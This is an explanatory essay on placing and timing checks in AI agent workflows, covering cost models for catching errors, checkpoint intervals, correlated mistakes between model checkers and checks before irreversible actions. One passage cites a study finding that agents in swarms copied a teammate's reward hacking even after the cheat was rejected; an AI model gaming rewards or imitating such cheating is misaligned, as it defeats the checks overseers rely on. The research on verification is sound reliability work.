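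Catalini and colleagues recognise these limits and propose that firms using highly autonomous AI carry insurance or set money aside in proportion to the possible harm. An insurer would then have a reason to demand checks. But it couldn't price the risk without standard incident reports and records of what the AI did, and even with them, some losses may be too large for private insurers. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, a summary of the research for MIT Sloan, Catalini predicts that companies that can guarantee their AI's work will profit from doing so. A firm that sells such a guarantee takes on its customers' losses, so it has the right incentive to check, at least up to the limit of the guarantee.

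The court cases suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. If looking up a citation costs $10 of a lawyer's time, a $2,500 fine, as in the Georgia divorce case, makes the check worthwhile whenever the chance of being fined for the citation is above 0.4%. Yet lawyers keep citing invented cases. Some may have thought they wouldn't get caught, but others probably didn't realise that the AI could invent a case, and a larger fine has little effect on someone who believes the chance of an error is zero. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate an AI system likewise rely on it more, and the quality of their work falls further.

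## Where in a workflow should the checks go?

Checking an AI search answer before anyone uses it protects every later use. In the running example, a wrong answer can reach 30 later uses, and the expected loss per answer is about $201 without checks. Suppose each check catches 75% of errors, checks miss errors independently of each other, and the firm corrects whatever it catches. The losses below exclude the cost of checking.

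One check at the source lets through a quarter of the wrong answers, so the expected loss falls to 0.25 × $201, or about $50. Checks at the 30 later handoffs work by reducing dependence, from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. With a fan-out of 2, b × w falls from 1.8 to 0.45, and

M = 1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + 0.45^3 + 0.45^4 = 1.78

The expected loss is then $9 × 1.78, or about $16. Adding the source check cuts it to a quarter of that, or about $4.

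| Where the checks go | Number of checks | Expected loss per answer | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | $201 | |
| The source | 1 | $50 | $151 |
| The first 2 handoffs | 2 | $57 | $72 |
| The last 16 handoffs | 16 | $130 | $4 |
| All 30 later handoffs | 30 | $16 | $6 |
| The source and all 30 handoffs | 31 | $4 | $6 |

The return falls quickly as the firm adds checks. Once it checks the source, checks at the first two handoffs save about $18 each. The next four save $2 each, the next eight save 22 cents each, and the last 16 save less than 2 cents each. Since each check costs $16, only those at the first two handoffs are worth adding, and they barely are. A second independent check at the source would be better, because it alone would save $38.

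Checking the source is so valuable partly because nothing else in the example can go wrong. If every output had its own 9% chance of a new error, later checks would also have value. Counting only the new errors, a check would be worth about $80 on each of the two analyses, $41 on each output at the next level, $19 on each at the level after that, and $6.75 on each of the last 16. At $16 per check, the firm would check everything except the last level.

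### Whether timing matters more than checking

The example also doesn't account for errors becoming harder to detect as they change form. In a third experiment, Singh and Pawar tested how this affects where checks should go, using the same 346 planted errors and running all four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared a workflow without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was a program that compared figures with the correct values, allowing a 2% difference.

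| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a firm checks at all. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. The checks at handoffs attached a correction for the next agent to use, whereas no agent came after the end check. The end check's 2.3-point advantage over no checks is therefore probably variation between runs. A fair test of timing would have let the end check send the report back for repair.

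Their first experiment is better evidence on timing because it used the same detectors at every stage. The matching program's detection rate fell from 91.9% at early stages to 67.1% at late ones. Early checks therefore have an advantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between 16.2% and 58.4%. A late check would still be well worth having if it found two-thirds of the errors and those errors could be fixed.

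The three handoff checks also overlapped heavily. The first caught 75.4% of the errors and missed 85. The other two caught only five of those 85, bringing the total caught to 76.9%.

Singh and Pawar's formula for survival multiplies the three miss rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The formula treats the checks as independent, which implies that together they would catch about 89% of errors, not 77%. The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and changes in how the agents wrote numbers. Such changes could explain why all three checks missed the same figures, but then the checks would not be independent. The formula also leaves out errors that disappear without any check, as about 39% did in the ordinary workflow. It comes fairly close to the measured rate partly because these two mistakes offset each other.

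The second and third checks may still have helped to enforce corrections. After the first check, 70.2% of the altered figures still appeared in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the workflow without checks. After the second check, only 24.6% remained in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The Analyst may have kept using many figures that the first check had flagged, or it may have repeated them while noting the correction. Either way, catching an error at a handoff doesn't guarantee that the next agent will stop repeating it.

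The reports with handoff checks had the lowest quality score, 3.93. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check flagged an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it, leaving a gap. Only one of the 266 flags was wrong, so false alarms weren't the problem. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value in the next agent's context instead of relying on that agent to follow a note.

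The score is a weak measure. It measured internal consistency without comparing the report with the filings, so a consistent report based on a false cost figure could score well. Reports with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no checks, even though that check couldn't change them. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 0.51-point difference between the end check and the handoff checks.

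### How often to check a long chain

In a long chain of similar steps, a firm also has to decide how many steps to complete between checks. It can check after every k steps and save the result if it passes. If the result fails, the workflow returns to the last saved result, called a **checkpoint**, and redoes the steps since then. A smaller k reduces the work lost when a check fails but increases the money spent on checks.

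Zhao and colleagues, who also derived the odds formula for repeated checks, calculated the best interval between checks. Let g be the error rate at each step and v the work a check takes, measured in steps, so v = 1 means a check takes as much work as one step. Assume the check never makes a mistake.

One attempt at a segment costs k + v. All k steps are right with probability (1 − g)^k, so the workflow needs an average of 1 / (1 − g)^k attempts. Dividing the total by k gives the cost per completed step:

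(1 + v/k) / (1 − g)^k

When errors are rare, this is approximately

1 + v/k + gk + gv

The first term is the work itself. The second is the price of the check, spread over k steps, and it shrinks as segments get longer. The third is the cost of redoing failed segments, which grows with their length. The last term doesn't depend on k. The total is smallest when the second and third terms are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

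k = √(v/g)

The best interval between checks would double only if each check took four times the resources or the error rate fell to a quarter of its current level.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a 16-digit number by one constant, added another, and kept the last 16 digits. The error rate was about 4.9% per step. They counted each check as 0.874 of a model call, based on measurements of the model checking one step. The square-root rule gives a check every 4.2 steps, and the exact formula, which the table uses, gives one every 3.8.

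| Steps between checks | Cost of a 16-step chain, in model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 37.7 |

Checking every two steps costs only 7% more than checking every four, and checking every eight costs 11% more, so a firm can choose a reasonable interval without a precise error rate.

Zhao and colleagues applied a selection rule to separate calibration data and chose to check every four steps, from a range of methods that included majority votes and checks on single steps. On 100 new chains, this method failed once and used an average of 25.2 model calls per chain, slightly more than the formula predicts. Of the methods that met their target of at most 10% failures, it used the fewest calls. In a related test without checks, the model completed only 51 of 100 chains correctly.

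However, the segment check was a program, not the model. It combined the known constants for the whole segment into one formula and calculated the correct result directly. Zhao and colleagues counted it as a model call. The test shows that the rule picks a good interval when such a check exists, but a firm with a program that calculates the right answer wouldn't need the model.

An AI checker would probably have to redo most of the work in a segment, so checking four steps would take about four times as much effort as checking one. If effort is proportional to length, longer segments save no checking effort and waste more work when they fail, so it is best to check after every step. The square-root rule only makes sense if part of the effort is the same however long the segment is, such as the time a person needs to open a report and remember what it is about.

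A workflow can also combine frequent light checks with occasional thorough ones, which can take less work than using either kind alone. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps go wrong. A light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of correct results. A perfect check of a whole segment takes as much work as two steps. Using only the perfect check, about every five steps, brings the total to 1.81 steps' worth of work per step. Using only light checks, two on each step, brings it to 1.63 but leaves up to a 5% chance of failure over 1,020 steps. Using one light check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps brings it to 1.41 and leaves no errors.

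Operators of large computing jobs have used a version of the square-root rule since the 1970s to decide how often to save their work. *From Detection to Recovery*, a 2026 analysis of a model-training run on 504 processors, applies it to a system that failed about every 56 hours and took 18 to 32 seconds to save. With saves every 82 minutes in one phase, saving and lost work together took up 1.82% of running time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

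That version of the rule gives √(2v/g), which is about 41% longer. Operators notice a crash immediately, so on average they lose only half a segment, whereas they lose the whole segment when a calculation is wrong.

If a check takes almost no time or compute, the rule favours checking constantly. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) did this for mathematics. While a model wrote its solution, a program picked out completed equations and tested whether the two sides were equal. Each test took about 25 milliseconds. When an equation failed, the program deleted whatever followed it, added a note about the mistake, and let the model continue from there.

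On 2,700 problems, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across three open-weight models, which wrote 6% to 7% more text. The program deleted an average of 1 to 16 tokens each time, so the models lost little work. Almost all of the improvement was in solutions where the program had found a failed equation.

People need longer intervals between checks because each interruption takes time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise AI agents. The participants typically noticed that a result was wrong, read through the agent's history from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step seemed to defeat the purpose of using an agent.

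Zhou and colleagues built this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation, then tested it with 48 people. The intermediate checks reduced average task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. A person who notices that something went wrong in a long workflow still has to find the error, and a shorter segment leaves less to search.

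### Which steps to check in a branched workflow

Many workflows divide into branches and combine the results later. In their paper on the *Sherlock* system, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, tested which steps in such workflows most need a check. They changed an agent's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then measured how much the final result's accuracy fell. The tests covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs.

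Faults in the last step did the most damage, because nothing came afterwards to correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, and those in between did the least. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than steps with few. The number of later steps that used an output made little or no difference.

Given a limited budget, Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then the intermediate steps with the most inputs. In the running example, a check at the last level is worth little, and fan-out makes an early error expensive. The priorities differ because Ro and colleagues counted only whether the final result was right, while in the running example every use of the market figure has its own $100 at stake.

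Suppose five steps follow one another, each with a 9% error rate. Each later step adopts a wrong input 90% of the time, and only the last output has any value. Without checks, about 31% of final outputs are wrong. A check on the first output that catches 75% of errors lowers this to 28%. A check on the final output with the same catch rate lowers it to 8%, because it can catch errors from all five steps. Even a final check that caught only half of the errors would lower it to 16%.

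A firm whose losses all come from the final product should start by adding checks at the end of the workflow, as long as it can still detect and repair the errors there. Early checks become more valuable if people act on intermediate outputs. People often use a market figure at both stages, since one team may sign a contract based on a draft forecast while another waits for the finished plan.

Checks can cost far more than the work itself. In Ro and colleagues' measurements across combinations of check and task, checking a single output increased the time by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times. Some checks used several extra model calls or a model almost nine times as large as the one doing the work. The most expensive checks weren't always the most accurate, and some made the results worse.

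A check can also take resources away from the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models agents with a fixed budget at each handoff for a summary, the next agent's work, a check and one retry. In the model, a check is sure to help if the checked step, with a retry but less budget for the work, fails no more often than an unchecked step with the full budget. A high catch rate alone doesn't guarantee that the checked step meets this condition.

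Sherlock reduces the cost of checking by learning which kind of check suits each task. It also lets later steps start while a check is still running. If the check changes the output enough to matter, Sherlock discards the later work and repeats it. Starting early usually saves time because most checks leave the answer unchanged. For many checks on instructions, code and maths, the revised output matched the original 60% to 80% of the time or more. For some checks on tasks that use software tools, it matched only 10% to 13% of the time, so starting early would waste a lot of work.

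Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checks. Running ahead shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the test set. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may fail at different steps. A firm could instead test its own workflow, as Yu and colleagues did when they used REPA to choose which agent to repair.

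### A few strong checkers or many cheaper ones

When agents exchange messages instead of passing work in one direction, no step is clearly first or last. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of cheap, unreliable agents that tend to copy their neighbours, with a few better agents that move the group towards the correct answer. A firm with a fixed budget has to decide how good these correctors should be and where to put them.

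In the model, the firm should buy many medium-quality correctors if each extra dollar adds less accuracy than the one before. If accuracy rises steeply enough with spending, it should spend the money on one strong corrector instead. The exact result assumes that every agent can exchange messages with every other.

Itkin measured the accuracy of Qwen3 models of different sizes. The models were given some evidence and two possible answers. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned an average probability of 86% to the right answer. A model with 1.7 billion reached 94%, and models up to 32 billion stayed at about 95% or 96%. For this kind of check, a firm would do better with many small models. But when the models had to predict what a computer program would print, those with up to 1.7 billion parameters did no better than guessing, so adding more of them wouldn't have helped. A model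 with 14 billion was right about 72% of the time.

For the second decision, Itkin tested 25 copies of a small Qwen3 model, six of which always gave the wrong answer. The correctors always gave the right answer. When they were in the most connected positions, fewer than two were needed on average to give the right answer an even chance of winning. When their positions were random, about seven were needed. When Itkin replaced them with real models that were right 89% of the time, about four were needed in the most connected positions and about ten in random ones.

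The agents in these tests had no evidence of their own and could only copy one another. As Itkin gave them more evidence, the benefit of well-connected positions shrank to nothing. An analyst with good independent data therefore needs a well-placed checker less than one who relies on colleagues' reports does. A checker in a central position can also spread its own mistakes to the whole group.

The same model gives a reason to check early. On a sparse network where each agent has five neighbours, if the group starts evenly split, the true claim prevails when correctors outnumber the agents that spread the false one. Once everyone else believes the false claim, correctors must make up at least about 28% of the group to reverse it. These thresholds come from mathematics and simulations, and nobody has measured them in a working company. But they fit the common experience that stopping a wrong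 figure from circulating is easier than getting everyone to abandon it.

### Errors that only a late check can find

Some errors arise only when a later step combines its inputs. Suppose one analysis estimates a product's sales in the United States and another estimates its costs worldwide. Both can be correct, but a profit forecast that subtracts those costs from those sales is wrong. Checking each analysis separately wouldn't catch the mistake. Singh and Pawar recommend a check wherever parallel branches meet, although they tested only a single chain. Ro and colleagues' finding about steps with many inputs supports the recommendation.

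Checks on individual steps can also miss a mistake in the overall approach. Elimelech and colleagues' program tests whether an equation is true, but not whether it helps to answer the question. Every line of a solution can therefore pass, even if the solution starts from a misreading of the problem or a false assumption. The Analyst's arithmetic in the Boeing example would pass a check for the same reason.

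A late check matters most just before an action that nobody can undo. A firm can correct a wrong forecast, but it may not be able to recover a payment or withdraw a public announcement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, distinguishes checks on a complete plan, checks on each action before it happens, and reviews after the task. A review after the task is too late to prevent harm from a mistake made during it, though it can help prevent the next mistake.

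A final check is still needed after early checks if most of the money is at stake at the end. Suppose a firm uses a market figure to decide on a purchase that would lose $100,000 if the figure were wrong, and the figure passes through four handoffs before the decision. With a 9% error rate, a 75% catch rate at the source and a dependence of 0.9 at each handoff, the chance of a purchase based on a wrong figure is still about 1.5%, and the expected loss is $1,476. A $16 final check that caught only half of the remaining errors would save $738 on average.

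*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) provides evidence for checking at the action itself. Its agents were supposed to complete a verification step before changing records. Without enforcement, they made 4.3% of their changes too early. When the work was divided into phases with limits on what the agent could do in each, the rate was 4.4% and task success fell from 46% to 20%. A simple rule that blocked any change until verification was complete prevented all early changes, and task success was 49%.

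Programs can make some of these checks quickly. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that examines a computer command before an agent runs it. The checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands and rejected 10% of valid ones, and a typical check took less than three milliseconds. Half of the invalid commands contained a basic mistake, such as the name of a program that didn't exist, and the checker could find all of those without any false alarms.

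Althoubi also studied errors that give no warning. If an agent is told to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and someone has since added a line above them, it will overwrite the wrong text and report success. In tests where lines had moved by one, instructions that used line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files. Instructions that quoted the exact text to replace never caused silent damage, because they failed if the text didn't match. A firm can apply the same idea to an AI workflow by requiring an agent to give the source and exact wording behind a figure before acting on it.

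These programs check only whether an action is valid, so a correctly formatted order to hire 20 people would pass even if the market figure behind it were wrong. *POLAR* (2026) instead tests whether an action can be reversed, and blocks it if there is no acceptable way to undo it. The evidence for this method is modest: it improved average results for four of six agents on airline bookings. It also requires someone to record beforehand which actions can reverse which others.

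Actions that can't be reversed also limit how far a workflow should run ahead of its checks. Sherlock can discard a draft if an earlier answer turns out wrong, but it can't take back a payment. Later steps can prepare the payment while the check runs, but they should wait for the result before sending it. Singh and Pawar recommend similar caution before an agent saves a claim to long-term memory, because every later agent that reads the memory could adopt the claim.

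The last check should cover both the final document and the work that produced it. In the Chinese ship case, officials found the error by examining how the analyst had produced the report. A manager about to approve a hiring plan can do the same by asking which figures the decision depends on and opening the original source for each one.

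## What happens when the checker makes the same mistake?

Thirty checks can do less good than one if they all miss the same errors. In the running example, checks at all 30 later handoffs cut the expected loss from $201 to $16 per answer, but only if each check misses errors independently of the others. Suppose instead that all 30 miss the same quarter of wrong answers. They stop the other three-quarters at the first handoff, so each of those costs only the $100 local loss. Each one they miss costs the full $2,237. The expected loss per answer is then

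9% × (0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $2,237) = $57

One check at the source leaves an expected loss of $50, because catching an error there also prevents the local loss. If the other 30 checks have the same blind spot as the source check, adding them would cost $480 per answer, at $16 each, and would not reduce that loss.

Real checks usually overlap only partly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim, which works for any two checks. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of errors that each check misses. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is

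p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The table applies this to two checks at the source in the running example, each with a 75% catch rate.

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Expected loss | Saved by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | $13 | $38 |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | $22 | $28 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | $31 | $19 |
| 0.75 | 20.3% | $41 | $9 |
| 1 | 25.0% | $50 | $0 |

The earlier rule that each extra check multiplies the odds of error by the same ratio holds only in the top row. A second check that costs $16 and raises no false alarms is worth adding only when the correlation is below about 0.58.

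### How often models make the same mistakes

A model asked to check its own answer often repeats the original mistake, because it has the same training both times. Rewording the question may not help much. *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about how companies could work together, asked models the same questions in two languages. Three Qwen models each gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21.5% to 26.2% of the questions, and Gemma3-12B did so for 38.8%.

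A model from another company can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A firm that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that share many errors.

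*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often produced a wrong answer anyway.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a group of models is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

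k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. By the same measure, people's votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli counted whatever most of 100 people chose as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations.

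A correlation of 0.39 still leaves a second check with some value. In the running example, it would save $23 instead of $38.

Correlations between pairs of models can make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer to any of the 17. A few mistakes in the answer key would change such a small count, but Chen found a similar problem with programming, where all the models tested failed the same 7.9% of tasks.

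Using a checker from a different model family reduces shared errors less than the correlations between models' errors suggest. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge whether claims were true, using the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than one from a different family.

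Some pairs of models are nearly independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared where models went wrong across 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors. The two studies used different model versions and measures, so a firm can't use either figure to predict how independent the two models would be on its own work.

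A firm can test whether two checks miss the same errors by planting 100 errors and recording which ones each check misses. If each check misses 25 and the checks are independent, both should miss about six of the same errors. If both miss the same 20, the second check catches only five of the 25 errors the first missed.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A firm could ask two models whether a market is larger than $5 billion and, separately, whether it is $5 billion or smaller. Exactly one correct answer is yes, so if both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test can't detect a shared error if both models get both questions wrong, because each model's answers are consistent with each other.

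### When unanimous agreement is a warning

Many workflows send an answer for further checking only when several agents disagree. This works badly if the agents all relied on the same wrong source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* shows why with a mathematical model of nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question.

In the model, each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, the agents share bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A firm can send about a quarter of the decisions to a checker that is right 98% of the time. The table compares three ways of choosing which decisions to send. The percentages for 5–4 votes follow from the model's assumptions.

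| | Agents wrong 80% of the time with bad evidence | Agents wrong 90% of the time with bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 votes that are wrong | 26% | 21% |
| Unanimous votes that are wrong | 10% | 24% |
| Final error rate, checking close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Final error rate, checking at random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Final error rate, checking where the expected gain is largest | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When bad evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, a unanimous vote is more likely to be wrong than a 5–4 vote. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 121 are unanimous and right, and 39 are unanimous and wrong. Almost all of those 39 come from the 100 cases with bad evidence. Checking close votes is then worse than checking at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

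These results assume that the checker is just as accurate when the agents' evidence is bad. If it always makes the same mistake as the agents in those cases, checking every decision gives an error rate of 11.8% in the milder scenario, slightly higher than the 11.6% without checks.

The votes in that study are synthetic, but real models also agree on wrong answers. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on claims in which a number had been changed. The models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, about three times as many as they would have if their misses were independent. A firm that checked only disagreements would never examine those claims.

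Agents that see each other's work can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copied a teammate's cheating even when the cheat had been rejected. This finding concerns conduct, not factual error.

### When a tool misleads both the agent and the checker

An agent and its checker can both reason correctly and still accept a false answer if they rely on the same incomplete tool output. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in an AI research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. The archive had 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could easily conclude that there were only 20, and a checker that compared the answer with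 the output would see no conflict.

Jeffries built 40 test cases from four kinds of defect in the system. Each case had two versions of the same tool result, one with the original kind of omission and one that stated the missing information clearly. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version five times, for 1,200 runs in total. Jeffries used eight cases to refine the grading and the other 32 for the main results.

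In a separate test, three models checked the same false answer with each version of the tool output, so only the output's wording could change their verdicts.

| What the output left out | False claims by agents, incomplete wording | False claims by agents, clear wording | False answers accepted by checkers, incomplete wording | False answers accepted by checkers, clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
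| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| The limit on the number of results | 62% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Which numbering system an ID came from | 100% | 94% | 60% | 47% |

For the first three defects, the clear wording changed all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. The checkers also accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers that agents had actually written from the incomplete versions.

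To find out what the checkers needed to catch errors, Jeffries gave them 46 of the agents' false answers about search coverage and result counts. The checkers accepted the answers 96% of the time when asked whether the tool output supported them, and 98% of the time when asked whether they were correct. When Jeffries added the missing facts but asked only about support, the checkers accepted 61%. They rejected every false answer when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness.

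Documents and page scans had separate ID numbers, but almost every document's ID was also the ID of an unrelated scan. Clear labels did little to stop agents from presenting document IDs as scan IDs. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference, for example by rejecting an ID of the wrong type.

The experiment doesn't show how common such tools are, because Jeffries chose cases with known defects. The agents also had only one tool result and couldn't search again, whereas a working agent might be able to. The clear wording sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so the facts alone might have had a smaller effect.

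Jeffries asked coding agents to check whether the output each tool gave the model matched what the tool had done. The agents found twelve more similar defects in the archive system and others in two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. A firm could run the same comparison on its search tools before paying for more checks on the answers.

### When a check stops working unnoticed

A check can also lose its value over time. In Anand and Singh's model, this happens to the cheap test when its tool degrades. The firm can't observe the degradation directly, so it updates its estimate of the chance of degradation using a warning signal that appears more often when the tool is degraded.

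In one setting, a wrong output costs 10 units, the cheap test costs 0.35 and a more robust check costs 1.5. When the tool degrades, the cheap test catches only a fifth as many errors as before. The firm should switch to the robust check once it thinks the tool is more than about 34.5% likely to be degraded. Waiting until degradation is more likely than not would let through errors that cost too much.

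The firm reaches that point faster when the warning is much more common with a degraded tool than with a working one. Suppose the firm starts by estimating a 3% chance that the tool is degraded, and the warning appears 2% of the time when the tool works properly. If the warning appears 90% of the time when the tool is degraded, one warning raises the estimate to 58%, and the firm should switch. If it appears only 30% of the time, one warning raises the estimate to 32%, just below the threshold.

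With the stronger signal, switching between checks left 13.7% of outputs wrong in the simulations, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. Anand and Singh chose the prices and catch rates, and none of the figures comes from a working AI system. Their robust check also doesn't depend on the faulty tool, and switching could be much less useful if it did.

An AI checker can change while its model name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of spacecraft rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April. A firm could miss a decline as easily as it could miss this improvement. The firm can watch for a decline by regularly testing the checker on a few outputs it knows are wrong.

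The errors used to test a checker need to resemble those in the firm's current work. Zhou and Lin's three models seemed safe when tested on false claims that contradicted themselves, accepting only about 1% of them, but they accepted 42.9% of claims with altered numbers.

### People who check, and AI that checks AI

People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli's results suggest this, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with an average of 0.77 for the three models it tested. But a person who reads a fluent AI answer first may accept it, as many participants did in the earlier experiment with questions about a video.

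A high volume of work lowers the catch rate even if reviewers never get tired. At 16 minutes per check, one person can check 30 AI search answers in an eight-hour day. If the system produces 60, the reviewer can check only half of them, so a catch rate of 75% on checked answers becomes 37.5% overall. In the running example, the expected loss per answer would rise from $50 to $126. The reviewer could instead spend eight minutes on every answer, but would then have to skip half of the sources.

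In Glean's *The UK’s AI policies are stronger than its verification habits*, 37% of UK workers who use AI, and 36% of those in the US, said they sometimes passed on AI-assisted work they hadn't fully checked. Glean sells AI software to businesses, and people may misreport their own habits, but the finding is consistent with how rarely people open sources.

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a November survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a market research company, in which 56% had relied on AI for a major decision and later learned that what it told them was false or misleading. Some were using one AI to check another even though they knew that AI makes mistakes.

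The 56% is a share of leaders, not of decisions, so it isn't an error rate. It also reflects only mistakes that somebody discovered. If two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, a leader who relied on them might never have found out.

Using AI to check AI can still be worthwhile. In the running example, a check that costs a few cents pays off even if it saves $9 instead of $38. The danger is that a firm will treat agreement between the systems as proof and stop looking at the sources.

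### What makes a check independent

Checking the original source is often the best way to avoid a shared mistake, because the checker no longer has to rely on what a model learned in training. Zhou and Lin tested this by giving the same three models a trusted reference for each claim. A majority of the models accepted 42.7% of the claims with altered numbers when they had no references, and none when they did. The task was easy, since each reference directly contradicted the altered number. But full abstracts also helped a panel of larger models judge 190 false scientific claims, reducing wrong acceptances from 44 to 2.

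The checker has to find the right source first. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search program to find evidence for scientific claims, the share of false claims that the three small models accepted fell from 21.1% to 1.6%. But the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%, so the firm would have to replace or recheck many correct answers.

References can distract a checker from other mistakes. The models accepted 13.8% of the false claims that contradicted themselves when they always received references, compared with 1.3% without them. A source can also be wrong, and then every check that uses it will repeat the error.

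Checking an answer with a different method can help when no single source settles the question. An analyst could estimate a market's size from the sellers' revenues, then from the number of customers and their average spending. The two estimates are independent only if they use different underlying figures. Using a different type of AI model for the check may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of model for grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the cheaper models.

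An ordinary program can recalculate a growth rate, compare a figure with a database or apply a fixed eligibility rule without depending on a language model's judgement. *Confidently Wrong* recommends compiling rules once, so that the same input always gives the same result. This prevents unnoticed changes, but the program will also repeat any mistake in the rule. Running such a test at all 30 handoffs therefore adds little to running it once, unless the later outputs contain new errors.

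Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, because a program can check that every step follows from stated assumptions. It is most useful for mathematics and software, where people can state precisely what they want to prove. They can still state the wrong thing, and a proof can't show that a factual assumption is true. In the Boeing example, someone could prove that the growth rate follows from the two cost figures, but they would have to open the filing to discover that one was wrong.
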